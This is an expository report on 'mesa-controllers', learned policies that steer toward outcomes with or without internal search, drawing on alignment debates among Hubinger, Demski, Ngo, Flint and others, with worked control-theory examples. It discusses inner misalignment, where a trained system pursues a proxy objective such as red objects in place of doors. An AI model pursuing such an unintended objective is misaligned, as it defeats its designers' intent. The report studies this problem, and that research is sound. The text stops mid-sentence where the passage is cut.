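# Mesa-controllers: learned strategies that steer toward the wrong objective without search

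## What is a mesa-controller?

A mesa-controller is a strategy that a machine-learning system has acquired through training and that effectively steers the world toward some outcome, by whatever internal means. The term comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Alignment researcher Abram Demski introduced it as a broader companion to the older term "mesa-optimiser", which covers only trained systems that search. Such systems consider several possible actions or plans, score them against an objective and choose one that scores well. A thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees without comparing any plans. Training might produce something that works on the same principle with far more skill and the wrong target, and a theory limited to mesa-optimisers would not cover it.

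Demski counts systems as mesa-controllers whether or not they search. The rest of this report is mainly about search-free mesa-controllers, which steer without comparing plans.

### How training selects a policy

A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. In current systems the rule is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values called weights. Programmers choose a measure of success, and a training process gradually adjusts the weights to improve it. The most common such process, gradient descent, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would improve or worsen the measure, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that improves it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the training process the base optimiser and its measure of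 success the base objective.

Training tests a policy only through its behaviour in the situations that come up in training. Two policies that behave alike there receive the same score, however much they differ elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The base objective is

O_base = 1 if the agent reached a door, and 0 otherwise.

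On these mazes a different objective,

O_alt = 1 if the agent reached something red, and 0 otherwise,

has the same value every time, so no amount of training on them can separate an agent that heads for doors from an agent that heads for red things. Now put the agent in mazes with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors. It may go to the blue door. It may blunder about and reach nothing of interest. Or it may find its way expertly to the red objects, in which case its skill has carried over to the new mazes and the intended target has not.

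The mechanism does not depend on search, although the paper's example is an agent that searches. An agent that plans a route to the nearest red object and an agent with a habit of turning toward red could both do well in training, and both would then end up at the wrong object.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses biological evolution as its larger example, with a warning not to press the analogy too hard. Evolution selects, roughly, for inclusive genetic fitness, the spread of an organism's genes through its own offspring and its relatives'. Plants meet that standard with fixed heuristics. Humans have brains that weigh options and pursue aims of their own, and few people care how common their genes are in the population. A decision not to have children can suit the person who makes it even though it scores very badly on genetic fitness.

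### Search as the defining feature

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser if it searches internally through candidates (outputs, plans, strategies, policies) for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. A system does not qualify just by producing good results. Their example is a bottle cap, which holds water in a bottle very well but runs no optimisation algorithm. Its designer did the searching, looking through possible tools for one that would do the job. Hubinger and colleagues also exclude ordinary image classifiers, which training has optimised for low error but which generally do not optimise anything themselves.

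A network could also run a planning algorithm, predicting the results of various plans and picking one whose predicted result scores well. If training produces such a network, there are two optimisers, the training process (the base optimiser) and the network itself. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the network a mesa-optimiser, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", because a meta-optimiser sits one level above the base optimiser and a mesa-optimiser sits one level below. The word refers to the whole network, not to a small agent hidden inside it. Demski calls the same thing a mesa-searcher, which has the advantage of naming the criterion, search.

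A mesa-searcher has a mesa-objective, the criterion by which it scores its candidates. No programmer writes this criterion. Training finds one that yields good results in the training situations, and it need not match the base objective. Labels inside the system are not enough to identify the mesa-objective, as Daniel Filan showed with a joke program when he interviewed Evan Hubinger on his podcast AXRP. The program has a variable named "my_utility", which holds the length of a path through a maze, and a function named "my_maximizer", which the programmer mistakenly wrote to minimise its input. Together they find the shortest path. Hubinger said the mesa-objective is the negative of the labelled utility, because that is what the search selects for.

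The behavioural objective, a looser notion, is the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise. Hubinger and colleagues define it as whatever would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring goals from observed actions. Every object trivially has a behavioural objective, since a reward function can give 1 for doing exactly what the object does and 0 for anything else. A bottle cap may have no more informative one. Other systems have an informative behavioural objective but no mesa-objective. On AXRP, Hubinger suggested OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, as a possible example. He guessed that the agents relied mostly on heuristics, with little search and no very coherent internal objective, although they were visibly playing to win. Filan suggested a thermostat as a clearer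 example, which Hubinger first called an edge case because it is so simple, then accepted.

Like a thermostat, a search-free mesa-controller does not score candidates, so it has no mesa-objective in the strict sense. Any account of what it aims at must be based on its behaviour or on some other internal feature, such as a stored target.

### Selection and control

Soon after the paper appeared, Demski (2019) objected in *Selection vs Control* that the word "optimiser" covers two different kinds of process. He started from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power, by which a process has more power the smaller the target it hits within a space of possibilities. Demski asked what that space consists of.

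Simulated annealing, a standard optimisation algorithm, chooses from a set of options that it can actually try. It generates and scores many options one after another, then outputs a single choice. Bad attempts waste only time, and trying one option does not change how good the others are. Demski calls this selection. A heat-seeking missile flies only one path, adjusting its course in response to its sensors. Each adjustment affects which later adjustments remain possible, and the missile cannot go back and try other paths. Demski calls this control. The missile's target is small only in comparison with flights that did not happen, so an observer who wants to measure its power has to decide which flights to count. The observer often has to infer the objective too, because a controller need not represent it anywhere.

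The same system can do both control and selection. A chess program is a controller because it has to win the game in front of it, where every move matters. It also does selection, because it chooses each move by examining many possible moves. Demski described search inside a controller as the best known method for building very powerful controllers. But he thought that systems start to resemble agents before that point, and he compared five cases.

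| System | Senses and reacts | Contains an explicit target | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes, though similar devices need not | No |
| Plant | Yes | Apparently not | No |
| Guided missile | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the chess program meets the 2019 definition of an optimiser. Nobody objects to excluding the bottle cap, but the missile is a harder case. As Demski describes it (he was not sure how real missiles work), it tracks its target using a simple model of the world, represents an objective within that model and uses explicit formulae to calculate what to do. The definition excludes it only because it does not compare options.

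Demski treated the line between selection and control as blurry. In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. The machines stay the same whatever the gambler does, as in selection, but every pull wins or loses real money, as in control. He also considered that the two words might name two ways of analysing a system, and that both are useful for a chess program. For the later term "mesa-controller", the most important difference is in the evidence each label needs. Calling something a selection process makes a claim about what goes on inside it, while calling it a controller only makes a claim about how effective it is.

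### Why the original authors kept to search

Hubinger and colleagues explain in a footnote that they ultimately worry about optimisation toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have such an objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary for this, or even sufficient.

One of the authors defended the assumption in a comment under *Selection vs Control*, arguing that a searching system given a very unfamiliar input will still pick an output that scores well on its mesa-objective, because search selects outputs by that objective, while a controller seems more likely to stop working. The commenter had fairly low confidence in this argument and granted that a system without search might behave coherently across a very broad range of situations. A distinction based purely on behaviour would be better, since behaviour ultimately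 causes the harm, but the authors had not managed to find one.

On AXRP, Hubinger gave a methodological reason for defining optimisers by their internals. Researchers want to know how likely training is to produce an optimiser, and the answer depends partly on inductive biases, the tendencies of a training process to arrive at some solutions (simple ones, for instance) more readily than others that fit the data equally well. Researchers can at least ask how simple a search procedure is, but it is much harder to ask how simple "something that behaves like an optimiser" is. Filan objected that gradient descent mostly selects on behaviour, which might make behaviour easier to predict. Hubinger replied that behaviour in training cannot distinguish a system with an internal objective from a collection of heuristics that produces the same results, although the two may act very differently in new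 situations. He argued that researchers have to look at the internals to explain which of them training produces.

Filan later asked whether "mesa-optimiser" is the right category, since a stored table of everything a dangerous mesa-optimiser would do is presumably as big a problem as the mesa-optimiser. Hubinger answered that training would be very unlikely to find such a table, which doesn't address Filan's point that the table would be just as dangerous. Hubinger also said in the interview that the search-based definition does not necessarily cover every kind of model that he and his co-authors were concerned about.

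Matthew Barnett argued in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* that the definition would exclude humans, supposedly the prototype of a mesa-optimiser, because people do most of their optimising implicitly. He preferred the term "malign generalisation". Hubinger said on AXRP that humans do qualify, though not as a central example. They run on habit much of the time, but they at least sometimes plan, and they may use planning to revise their habits. Vladimir Mikulik, another of the paper's five authors, has also moved somewhat away from the emphasis on mechanism. In *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, he recommends a companion post he had written more than a year earlier, partly because it emphasises the mechanism of optimisation less than the original work does.

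### Demski's wider term

The word "mesa-controller" already appears in the discussion under *Selection vs Control*. In 2020 Demski distinguished mesa-control from mesa-search, prompted by a debate about reinforcement-learning agents (which learn from rewards) that kept improving at a task after researchers had frozen their weights. Some people took this for mesa-optimisation, but such improvement is not evidence that an agent searches. The agent's policy may only be responding sensibly to what it has observed so far.

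*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (Demski, 2021) gave the fullest definition a year later. It uses "mesa-controller" for any effective strategy, including mesa-searchers and "dumber" strategies that nonetheless effectively steer toward an objective. Demski gives two examples of the dumber sort. One is a thermostat-like strategy, which registers a deviation from some condition and acts to reduce it. The other is a strategy that has memorised a number of effective interventions, much as a chess player may know the replies to a standard opening without working them out.

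Demski knew that most of his colleagues found mesa-control less worrying than mesa-search, because they doubted that a neural network would ever memorise highly effective strategies for an objective it wasn't trained on. He took that doubt seriously as a claim about training, but did not think it should affect the definition. He argued that if a mesa-searcher and a search-free controller are equally effective, they are equally concerning, because their consequences are the same. If search-free controllers turn out to be less dangerous, they are easier to guard against, but that is no reason to leave them out of the problem. He added that nobody has a sharp criterion for search, since methods range gradually from brute-force search to a lookup table.

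The argument from equal effectiveness is sound but conditional. It leaves open whether a search-free controller can match a mesa-searcher, especially in unfamiliar situations, where one of the 2019 authors, in a comment, expected controllers to break down. The argument does establish that the absence of search alone does not guarantee safety.

### Is every competent policy a mesa-controller?

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected in the discussion of *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that he could not see what would not count as a mesa-controller. He suggested that the term might just mean "capable" in practice. He disliked introducing unnecessary terms and preferred "competent policy". Competent policies could then be described as sometimes implementing search, learning or both, and possibly neither, with the prefix "mesa-" kept for search and learning when there is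 a risk of confusion. This wording would also make it clear that mesa-controllers are the default and mesa-searchers are a subset. Ngo did think the prefix was useful for showing that the trained policy is being discussed separately from the process that trained it. By the end of the exchange, he had begun to doubt the whole vocabulary, including "mesa-optimisation", and asked whether it is still useful to call a policy a mesa-optimiser if it receives a training update every minute.

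Ngo is right that the bare definition comes close to "competent policy", but a policy can be competent in ways that have little to do with steering. An image classifier that labels photographs very accurately is competent, yet it does not drive anything toward a particular state. If "steering" means bringing about a particular outcome from many starting points and despite disturbances, "mesa-controller" covers fewer policies than "competent" does, though its boundary is vague.

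A mesa-controller can be aligned or misaligned. A commenter asked why the definition included the word "misaligned", arguing that if the concept is useful, people will want to talk about aligned mesa-controllers too. Demski agreed and said he would consider editing it, and the current definition does not require misalignment. Alignment researchers are concerned about mesa-controllers with the wrong objective.

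Adam Shimi, who works on what it means for a system to be goal-directed, proposed thinking of inner optimisers as goal-directed systems, with or without search. He saw two motives for the original appeal to search. One was to talk about a system's objective without the problems of behavioural objectives, and the other was to have something definite about the system's internals from which to argue that training favours mesa-optimisation. He thought neither motive made search essential. He found it convincing that very high competence at a complex goal requires some internal representation of the goal, or at least some grasp of it, but he did not think this had to take the form of search. Demski considered a related criterion, whether a system represents its objective explicitly. He reasoned that there is little reason to expect a system without such a representation to misbehave consistently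 in the same direction. He thought this criterion might be the better definition for building a theory, but he kept mesa-control as the general thing to prevent.

Demski responded to the objection that his definition was too broad by adding the condition that a mesa-controller must not be totally myopic. He gave the example of a highly competent question-answering system that is totally myopic. Even if it is misaligned and gives bad answers, it is not systematically pushing the world in any direction. Demski said he was not sure how to define total myopia and that several definitions might be reasonable.

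If "myopic" means "without foresight", the condition excludes the thermostat, which responds only to the present reading. A commenter under *Selection vs Control* observed that a thermostat controls the temperature a few minutes from now without needing any model of it. The thermostat is Demski's own first example, so the myopia he has in mind must concern what a policy brings about over time, not whether it looks ahead. This reading has its own difficulty. A question-answering system might never look past the current question, but if its replies all favor one supplier's products, a great many of its users may still end up buying from that supplier.

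## How can a system steer toward an outcome without searching?

A thermostat works by negative feedback. A sensor measures some quantity, and the controller subtracts the measurement from a target to get the error. The controller then applies a correction that opposes the error and whose size depends on it. The sensor measures again, and the cycle repeats.

### A heated room

Suppose a room loses 0.1 degrees an hour for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside, and its heater adds 0.4 degrees an hour for every degree by which the room is below a target of 20. (Most household thermostats just switch the heater on and off, but variable heating makes the arithmetic easier.) If T is the temperature of the room and T_out the temperature outside, then

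change in T per hour = 0.4 × (20 − T) − 0.1 × (T − T_out).

The temperature stops changing when heating and heat loss are equal, which happens at T = 16 + 0.2 × T_out. When it is 0 degrees outside, the room settles at 16, where it gains and loses 1.6 degrees an hour. When it is 10 outside, the room settles at 18, where it gains and loses 0.8 degrees an hour. The starting temperature doesn't affect where the room settles, so on the colder day a room that starts at 5 degrees and a room that starts at 19 both end up at 16.

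So the heater steers the room, though imprecisely. A change of 10 degrees outdoors would eventually move an unheated room by 10 degrees, but it moves this one by only 2. The room never reaches 20 degrees, because the heater runs only while there is an error. At exactly 20 it would switch off, and the room would start to cool.

The engineering textbook *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) gives a general formula for the error that remains. The error equals the change the controller has to bring about multiplied by 1/(1 + kG), where k is the strength of the correction, or gain, and G is the effect that a constant input of one unit eventually has. Here k is 0.4 and G is 10, since steady heating of 1 degree an hour eventually makes the room 10 degrees warmer than the outside air. A fifth of the gap between the outdoor temperature and the target therefore remains, so the error is 4 degrees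 on the colder day and 2 on the milder one.

A higher gain reduces the error. In this idealised room, a gain of 4 would leave an error of only about half a degree on the colder day. But real heaters and rooms respond with a delay, so a strong correction continues after the temperature has passed the target. In an example from Åström and Murray, gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 50, 33 and 17 per cent, but the system oscillates more as the gain rises and becomes unstable at a gain of 8.

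A better remedy is to add a second term that accumulates the error over time. Say the heater adds a further 0.05 degrees an hour for every degree-hour of past error, where one degree-hour is an error of 1 degree lasting an hour. While the room is below 20 degrees, the total grows and so does the heating it adds. When it is 0 outside, the total settles at 40 degree-hours, which provides the 2 degrees an hour that the room loses at 20. When it is 10 outside, the total settles at 20 degree-hours and provides 1 degree an hour. The room reaches 20 in both cases, even though the controller doesn't measure the outside temperature. Åström and Murray prove that any such system, simple or complicated, has zero error if it settles. If the error settled at any other value, the accumulated total would keep changing, and so would the controller's output.

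If the sensor reads 5 degrees too high, it gives a reading of 20 when the room is at 15. The controller then computes an error of zero and leaves the heating as it is.

| Controller | Room temperature, 0 outside | Room temperature, 10 outside |
|---|---|---|
| No heating | 0 | 10 |
| Correction proportional to the error | 16 | 18 |
| The same, with accumulated error | 20 | 20 |
| Proportional correction, sensor 5 too high | 12 | 14 |
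| The same, with accumulated error | 15 | 15 |

With the accumulated term, the controller holds the room at 15 in both kinds of weather. If someone opens a window and heat escapes twice as fast, the room cools for a while and then returns to 15, if the heater is powerful enough. The term that makes a good controller reliable also makes this faulty one steer reliably to the wrong temperature. An inspector who found the stored target, which is still 20, would know the intended temperature but would also have to check the sensor to work out the actual one.

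Industry depends heavily on controllers of this kind. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97 per cent of the regulatory controllers used proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. The integral term is the accumulated error. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, which amounts to a crude straight-line forecast. Many controllers omit the derivative term. In a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, 94.4 per cent of controllers used only the proportional and integral terms.

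Model predictive control is a common method that does search. It repeatedly uses a model to look for a good sequence of future actions. Dierking, Khabbazi and colleagues (2026) report in *Scalable Supervisory HVAC Control for Linear Objectives* that the method is popular among heating and cooling researchers but that real-world adoption remains limited. None of this shows that simple feedback would be enough for harder tasks. Engineers chose the targets and tuned the gains of these PID controllers. Åström and Murray also describe advanced installations in which a higher-level controller sends targets to the PID controllers, which handle moment-to-moment control.

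### Optimisation finished in advance

The gains in the heated room were arbitrary. An engineer can instead choose a controller's gain by optimisation and leave the controller with nothing to optimise when it runs. Let x be the distance of some quantity from its desired value, and let the controller add a correction u at each step, so that

x(next) = x + u.

The penalty at each step is x² + u², where x is the deviation from the target and u is the correction. Starting from x = 10, removing the whole deviation at once gives a total penalty of 100 + 100 = 200, while doing nothing adds 100 at every step forever. The best policy corrects part of the deviation at each step.

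A mesa-searcher could find the right correction by comparing many possible sequences of corrections at every step. But the comparison can take place once, beforehand, for all values of x. Write Px² for the lowest total cost achievable from x, where P is an unknown number. (The cost has this form because doubling x doubles every correction in the best sequence and so quadruples the cost.) The best total from x is the cost of the present step plus the best total from wherever that step leads:

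Px² = the minimum over u of [x² + u² + P(x + u)²].

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −Px/(1 + P). Substituting this back in gives

P = 1 + P/(1 + P), or P² − P − 1 = 0.

This is the Riccati equation for the problem. Its positive solution is P = 1.618, which gives the rule u = −0.618x. Starting from x = 10, the rule takes x to 3.82, then 1.46, then 0.56, at a total cost of 161.8.

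McCausland's *A Simple Optimal Control Sequence in Terms of Fibonacci Numbers* (1972) solves the same system for a fixed number of steps by dynamic programming, solving the one-step problem first, using its answer to solve the two-step problem, and so on. If x must be zero at the end, the best correction with one step left is all of x. With two steps left it is 2/3 of x, with three it is 5/8, and with four it is 13/21. These are ratios of neighbouring Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. Byström, Lystad and Nyman's *Using Generalized Fibonacci Sequences for Solving the One-Dimensional LQR Problem* (2010) proves that such ratios converge for a wider family of one-dimensional problems. In this case the fraction converges to 0.618, so when many steps remain, the controller needs only that number.

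When the controller runs, it does one multiplication per step. It doesn't generate candidate actions, predict their outcomes or score them, yet from every starting point it makes the same corrections as a perfect mesa-searcher. This is amortised optimisation, in which the intensive computation happens in advance and produces a fast mapping from situation to response.

Gradient descent can set the control rule instead of an engineer. Consider a policy with a single adjustable weight w, so that u = wx. From a starting point of 10, its total cost is 200 when w is −1, 166.7 when w is −0.5, and lowest, at 161.8, when w is −0.618. A training process that lowers the cost step by step will move w toward −0.618. The base optimiser does the optimising during training, and the resulting policy only multiplies x by w.

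The rule so far always steers toward zero, but a small change gives it an explicit target:

u = −0.618(x − x*).

If x* is 50, the rule takes x from 10 to 34.7, then 44.2, then 47.8. Changing the stored x* makes the rule steer to a different value just as competently, so it is retargetable even though it does not search. But x* is only part of the original objective. The cost function also weighed the penalty for large corrections against the penalty for being off target, and the rule keeps that weighting only implicitly, in the fixed multiplier 0.618. If the penalty for large corrections became ten times as large, the right multiplier would be 0.27, and the rule could not work that out.

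A commenter on *Selection vs Control* with control engineering experience argued that people search only when they cannot do the control theory. Heating a Jacuzzi from 60 to 102 degrees Fahrenheit doesn't require testing different patterns of switching the heater on and off, because no pattern beats leaving it on until the water is warm enough. Demski mostly agreed but thought the argument tied search too closely to ignorance, since search is most useful in chess, where the rules are known and no information is hidden. The example works because knowing the rules of chess does not provide a formula for the best move, whereas the linear problem has a formula that fits in one number. Search becomes unnecessary when a person or training process can solve a problem in advance and the solution is compact enough to store.

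### From bottle cap to chess program

Demski's five cases, from the bottle cap to the chess program, can be read as a sequence in which each system has something the previous one lacks. The bottle cap, which comes first, cannot react to anything.

The thermostat adds feedback. Its target may be a stored number, but Demski pointed out that a similar device could link many sensors to many corrections in such a complicated way that the target is not stored in any one place. This can happen with only two parts. Suppose a heater in a well-insulated room adds 0.4 degrees an hour for every degree below 22, while a separate cooler removes 0.4 degrees an hour for every degree above 18. The room settles at 20, but someone checking the devices' temperature settings would find only 22 and 18.

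Demski describes a plant as being like a very complex thermostat. It uses the same kind of mechanism, but combines so many feedback processes that it achieves complicated goals in a complicated environment.

The guided missile adds a world model, an internal representation that predicts how the environment will change. The benefit is easy to calculate. Suppose a target is 400 metres to the north and moving east at 30 metres a second, and a pursuer travels at 50. A pursuer that always turns toward the target's present position follows a curved path and catches it after 12.5 seconds. A pursuer with a simple model assumes that the target will keep moving as it is and solves

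(50t)² = 400² + (30t)²

for the time t of the interception. The answer is 10 seconds, so the pursuer heads straight for a point 400 metres north and 300 metres east. If the target turns, the pursuer solves the equation again with new measurements. At no point does it compare routes.

In the discussion under *Selection vs Control*, a co-author of the 2019 paper doubted that formulae could go much further than this. If a rocket also had to identify a good target in an area and choose a path that evades countermeasures, the co-author would be somewhat surprised if the best policy needed no search. The same comment noted that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, seemed to do well in fairly complex games without any search built into their architecture. The co-author doubted that they were searching internally but did not rule it out. Demski thought the limit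 was extremely unclear and asked whether the fast Fourier transform, a fairly intricate algorithm for splitting a signal into its frequencies, should count as search.

The chess program adds search. Demski stressed that this kind of search happens inside a model and can be only as good as the model, whereas a controller succeeds or fails in the real environment. In chess, success in the model and success in the environment hardly differ, because the program's model of the rules is exact. Elsewhere they can differ completely. Another commenter observed that a system that searches for plans using a model that does not match the world may fail to optimise anything in its environment.

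Search also depends on something like control. A good search algorithm has to choose which option to evaluate next, and it cannot recover the computing time each evaluation uses. Demski described this as controller-style skill. Even a chess program's internal search is therefore not purely selection.

### Recognising steering from the outside

Systems that steer can differ so much internally that a test based on behaviour would be useful. The idea goes back at least to Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project did not succeed, but the essay became central to the founding of cybernetics, which studied complex systems in terms of feedback.

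Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed studying an object through its inputs and outputs, leaving aside its internal organisation. They called active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed toward a final condition. By this standard a target-seeking torpedo has a purpose of its own, but a clock does not, because its hands move toward no final condition, even though its maker built it for a purpose. They reserved the word "teleological", traditionally used for explanations in terms of ends, for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. This removed the old puzzle of how a future outcome could cause present behaviour, because the torpedo turns in response to an error that exists now.

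Rosenblueth and colleagues also distinguished feedback that predicts from feedback that does not. An amoeba moves toward the source that attracts it, like the first pursuer above, while a cat runs toward where the mouse is going to be. They saw that feedback can fail, as when a machine chasing a moving light swings too far, receives a stronger signal to turn back, swings too far the other way and finally misses. They compared this to patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

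The weak point of the 1943 definition is the phrase "may be interpreted", which the paper concedes is vague. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) offers a more testable definition. Flint calls a physical system an optimising system if it tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way. The system includes both the thing being changed and whatever is changing it, so for the heated room it consists of the room, the heater and the sensor.

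To apply the test to the room, an experimenter would start it at various temperatures, let in cold air, wait, and record where the temperature settles. It settles at 20 with a good sensor and the accumulated term, and at 15 with the faulty sensor. The experimenter does not need to know the number on the dial. This is a considerable advantage when testing search-free mesa-controllers, which may not store a target anywhere, as the heater and cooler show.

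Flint applies the definition to other cases. A capped bottle of water is not an optimising system, because the water stays where it is and a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. A satellite is not one either, because a push puts it into a different orbit and it does not return. A tree is an optimising system, because it grows toward its full size from a seed or a sapling and can sprout a new trunk even if someone cuts the old one off at the base. A neural network that identifies faces in images is not an optimising system, which fits the earlier distinction between competence and steering.

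Flint also proposes three ways of comparing systems that pass:

- Robustness is the variety and size of the disturbances that a system can absorb. The heated room copes with an open window but not with a cut power cable.
- Duality is the extent to which one part can be identified as doing the optimising and another as being optimised. The heater and its controls are separate from the air they warm, while a tree has no such division.
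- Retargetability is the ease with which a very small physical change gives the system a different target without making it less robust. Turning a dial, or changing x* in the linear rule, does this. To give a tree leaves of a different shape, someone would have to alter the genetic code in all its cells.

The definition is broad. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley satisfies it, and a critical reviewer commenting under *The ground of optimization* says it is essentially the standard mathematical notion of an attractor. The reviewer objects that the definition would put the spread of bacteria and runaway global warming in the same category as dangerous AI, though they call for different remedies. The reviewer also thinks the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer any world in a large class without knowing in advance which one it is in.

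*Defining optimization* also discusses attractors as a difficult case, along with the problem, already met with behavioural objectives, that any system can be said to aim at exactly what it did. Flint's test handles this last problem fairly well. Moving one billiard ball while the others are still rolling changes where they all come to rest, so their final arrangement was not a target in his sense.

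Flint accepts that the ball in the valley meets the definition, and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A barrier on the slope stops the ball, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over. This seems the right way to apply the definition to mesa-controllers, because it is easy to meet and the important information is which disturbances a system can overcome and where it ends up afterwards. The reviewer's point about learning may also be partly a matter of degree. The heating controller with accumulated error works in cold and mild weather without any input indicating which it is in, and its running total ends up at the right value for each, so it handles more than one world, though only a very small class of them.

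Flint requires a system to keep heading for its target when disturbed along the way, which excludes some behaviour that Rosenblueth and colleagues counted as purposeful. They observed that a snake strikes at a frog so fast that nerve signals from its eye probably could not alter the strike in time. If the frog moves after the strike begins, the snake misses. The snake may still hit frogs at many distances and angles, because it aims before it strikes.

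## When does a set of memorised responses count as a strategy?

Demski's definition of a mesa-controller includes a policy that has simply memorised a number of effective interventions. No obvious gap separates such a policy from a chess program, although people don't usually call a list of answers a strategy. Many methods lie between trying every option and storing every answer, and *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* arranges them in six steps.

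### From brute force to lookup table

1. Brute-force search tries every possibility. Someone who has forgotten the code of a four-digit padlock can try all 10,000.
2. Heuristic search uses rules of thumb to decide what to try first. A program planning a route to a city in the north can examine northbound roads before southbound ones.
3. Structured iteration exploits the form of the problem so that a few tries are enough. Newton's method finds the square root of 2 by taking a guess g and replacing it with the average of g and 2/g. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422, which is off by less than 0.00001.
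4. Direct calculation reaches the answer without any repeated tries. A farmer with 40 metres of fence who wants the largest possible rectangular field can write the area as w × (20 − w), set the derivative, 20 − 2w, to zero and get a width of 10 metres.
5. A decision tree asks a short series of questions and gives a response. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* points out that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Such rules might begin by checking for a line to complete, then for a line to block.
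6. A lookup table stores a response for each situation. A table for tic-tac-toe needs at most 3^9, or 19,683, entries, because each of the nine squares is empty or holds one of two marks.

Demski proposes not drawing a line between search and non-search anywhere in this range. All six kinds of method can be mesa-controllers if they steer effectively. Any line would be hard to defend. Newton's method, for example, produces one candidate after another, as a search does, but never goes back to choose among them.

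The lookup table is the hardest case to accept as a strategy. A commenter on Demski's post suggested that if an experienced chess player wrote a table that could beat the commenter, the table's apparent intelligence would really be the player's. That seems right about who deserves the credit, but the table would still beat the commenter.

Demski expected trained policies to compress their strategies a great deal, which would make them closer to decision trees or direct calculation than to literal tables. He also noted that a method without search can keep its knowledge of the goal separate from its knowledge of the world and combine the two. For example, the farmer's calculation combines a goal (a large area) with a fact about the world (there are 40 metres of fence).

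### Crossing a grid

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal square on an open 10 by 10 grid, moving up, down, left or right. Opposite corners are 18 moves apart, and with four choices at each move there are 4^18, or about 69 billion, sequences of that length. A brute-force program could check them all, while a heuristic search would examine squares nearer the goal first and could go almost straight there.

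Breadth-first search examines the squares one move from the start, then those two moves away, and so on, never examining the same square twice, so it visits at most 100 squares. It is hard to place in Demski's range because it may examine every square, as brute force would, but it exploits the structure of the problem to avoid nearly all of the 69 billion sequences. Once the robot can reach a square, the search can ignore other equally long routes to it.

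Direct calculation subtracts the robot's coordinates from the goal's. If the robot is in row 2 and column 9 and the goal is in row 7 and column 3, the robot has to go 5 rows down and 6 columns left. A decision tree can choose one move at a time by comparing rows and then columns. If the goal is below the robot, the robot moves down, and if the goal is above, it moves up. If the rows match, the robot moves left or right in the same way. This rule works for every start and goal.

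A lookup table for one fixed goal needs 100 entries, one for each square the robot might be in. A table for every goal needs 100 × 100, or 10,000 entries. Someone could fill in the larger table by applying the rule 10,000 times, and the robot would move the same way using either one. The rule is a compressed version of the table, and it can be so much shorter only because an open grid is so regular.

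If any of the 98 squares other than the start and the goal can contain a wall, there are up to 2^98 layouts for each start and goal, or about 3 followed by 29 zeros. That is too many to store separately in a table. The rule that compares rows and columns fails too, because it sends the robot into the first wall in its way. Breadth-first search still visits at most 100 squares. A robot can also navigate without search by keeping one hand on a wall, but it may take a very long route, and it will miss a goal that isn't beside that stretch of wall.

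The task is hard for a table because the layouts vary, not because of the walls. A table with 100 entries is enough for a single known maze with one fixed goal, however complicated the maze is.

### Moving the goal

The methods differ in another way when the goal moves or walls appear on the open grid.

| Method | If the goal moves | If walls appear |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | Search again, at most 100 squares | Search again, at most 100 squares |
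| Rule comparing rows and columns | Change the goal's row and column | Find a different rule |
| Table for one goal | Rebuild up to 100 entries | Rebuild up to 100 entries |
| Table for every goal | Use a different part of the table | Rebuild up to 10,000 entries |

A policy is retargetable if changing only its representation of the objective can make it pursue a different objective. Breadth-first search, the rule and the larger table are all retargetable, but the table for one goal is not. An inspector could find that table's goal by looking for the one entry that reads "stay", but moving that entry to another square would not bring the robot there, because the other entries would still lead to the old goal. Moving the goal from one corner to the opposite corner requires changing all 100 entries.

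A search may be hard to retarget if it depends on stored information that suits only one goal. Suppose a program speeds up its search for a route with a list of every square's distance from the goal. If the goal moves, the program will use the outdated list to examine squares in the wrong order, and may settle for a longer route than necessary.

Retargetability also depends on how many goals a policy can accept. The larger table accepts 100 goals. Breadth-first search needs only a test for whether a square is a goal, so the same procedure can look for the nearest of several goals. About 2^100 sets of squares could serve as those goals, and the table has no entries for sets.

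### Paying for optimisation in advance

One breadth-first search can fill in the table for a single goal. The search starts at the goal, works outward and records at each square the direction that leads back. It takes at most 100 visits to complete the table, and every later move takes only one lookup. Covering all 100 goals takes up to 10,000 visits, which is worthwhile only if the robot will make many trips.

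This is amortised optimisation, as in the previous section's control rule u = −0.618x. "Amortised" means that one computation serves many uses. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* contrasts amortised optimisation with direct optimisation, which works out a response to each new situation as it arises. A game program that examines a tree of possible moves before each turn is a direct optimiser. An amortised optimiser learns from examples to map situations to solutions, then applies that mapping to new situations.

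Let x be the situation, y a possible response and L(x, y) a measure of how bad the response is. A direct optimiser computes

response to x = the y that minimises L(x, y).

For the amortised case, let f be a network with weights w, and let y* be a known good response to x. Training chooses

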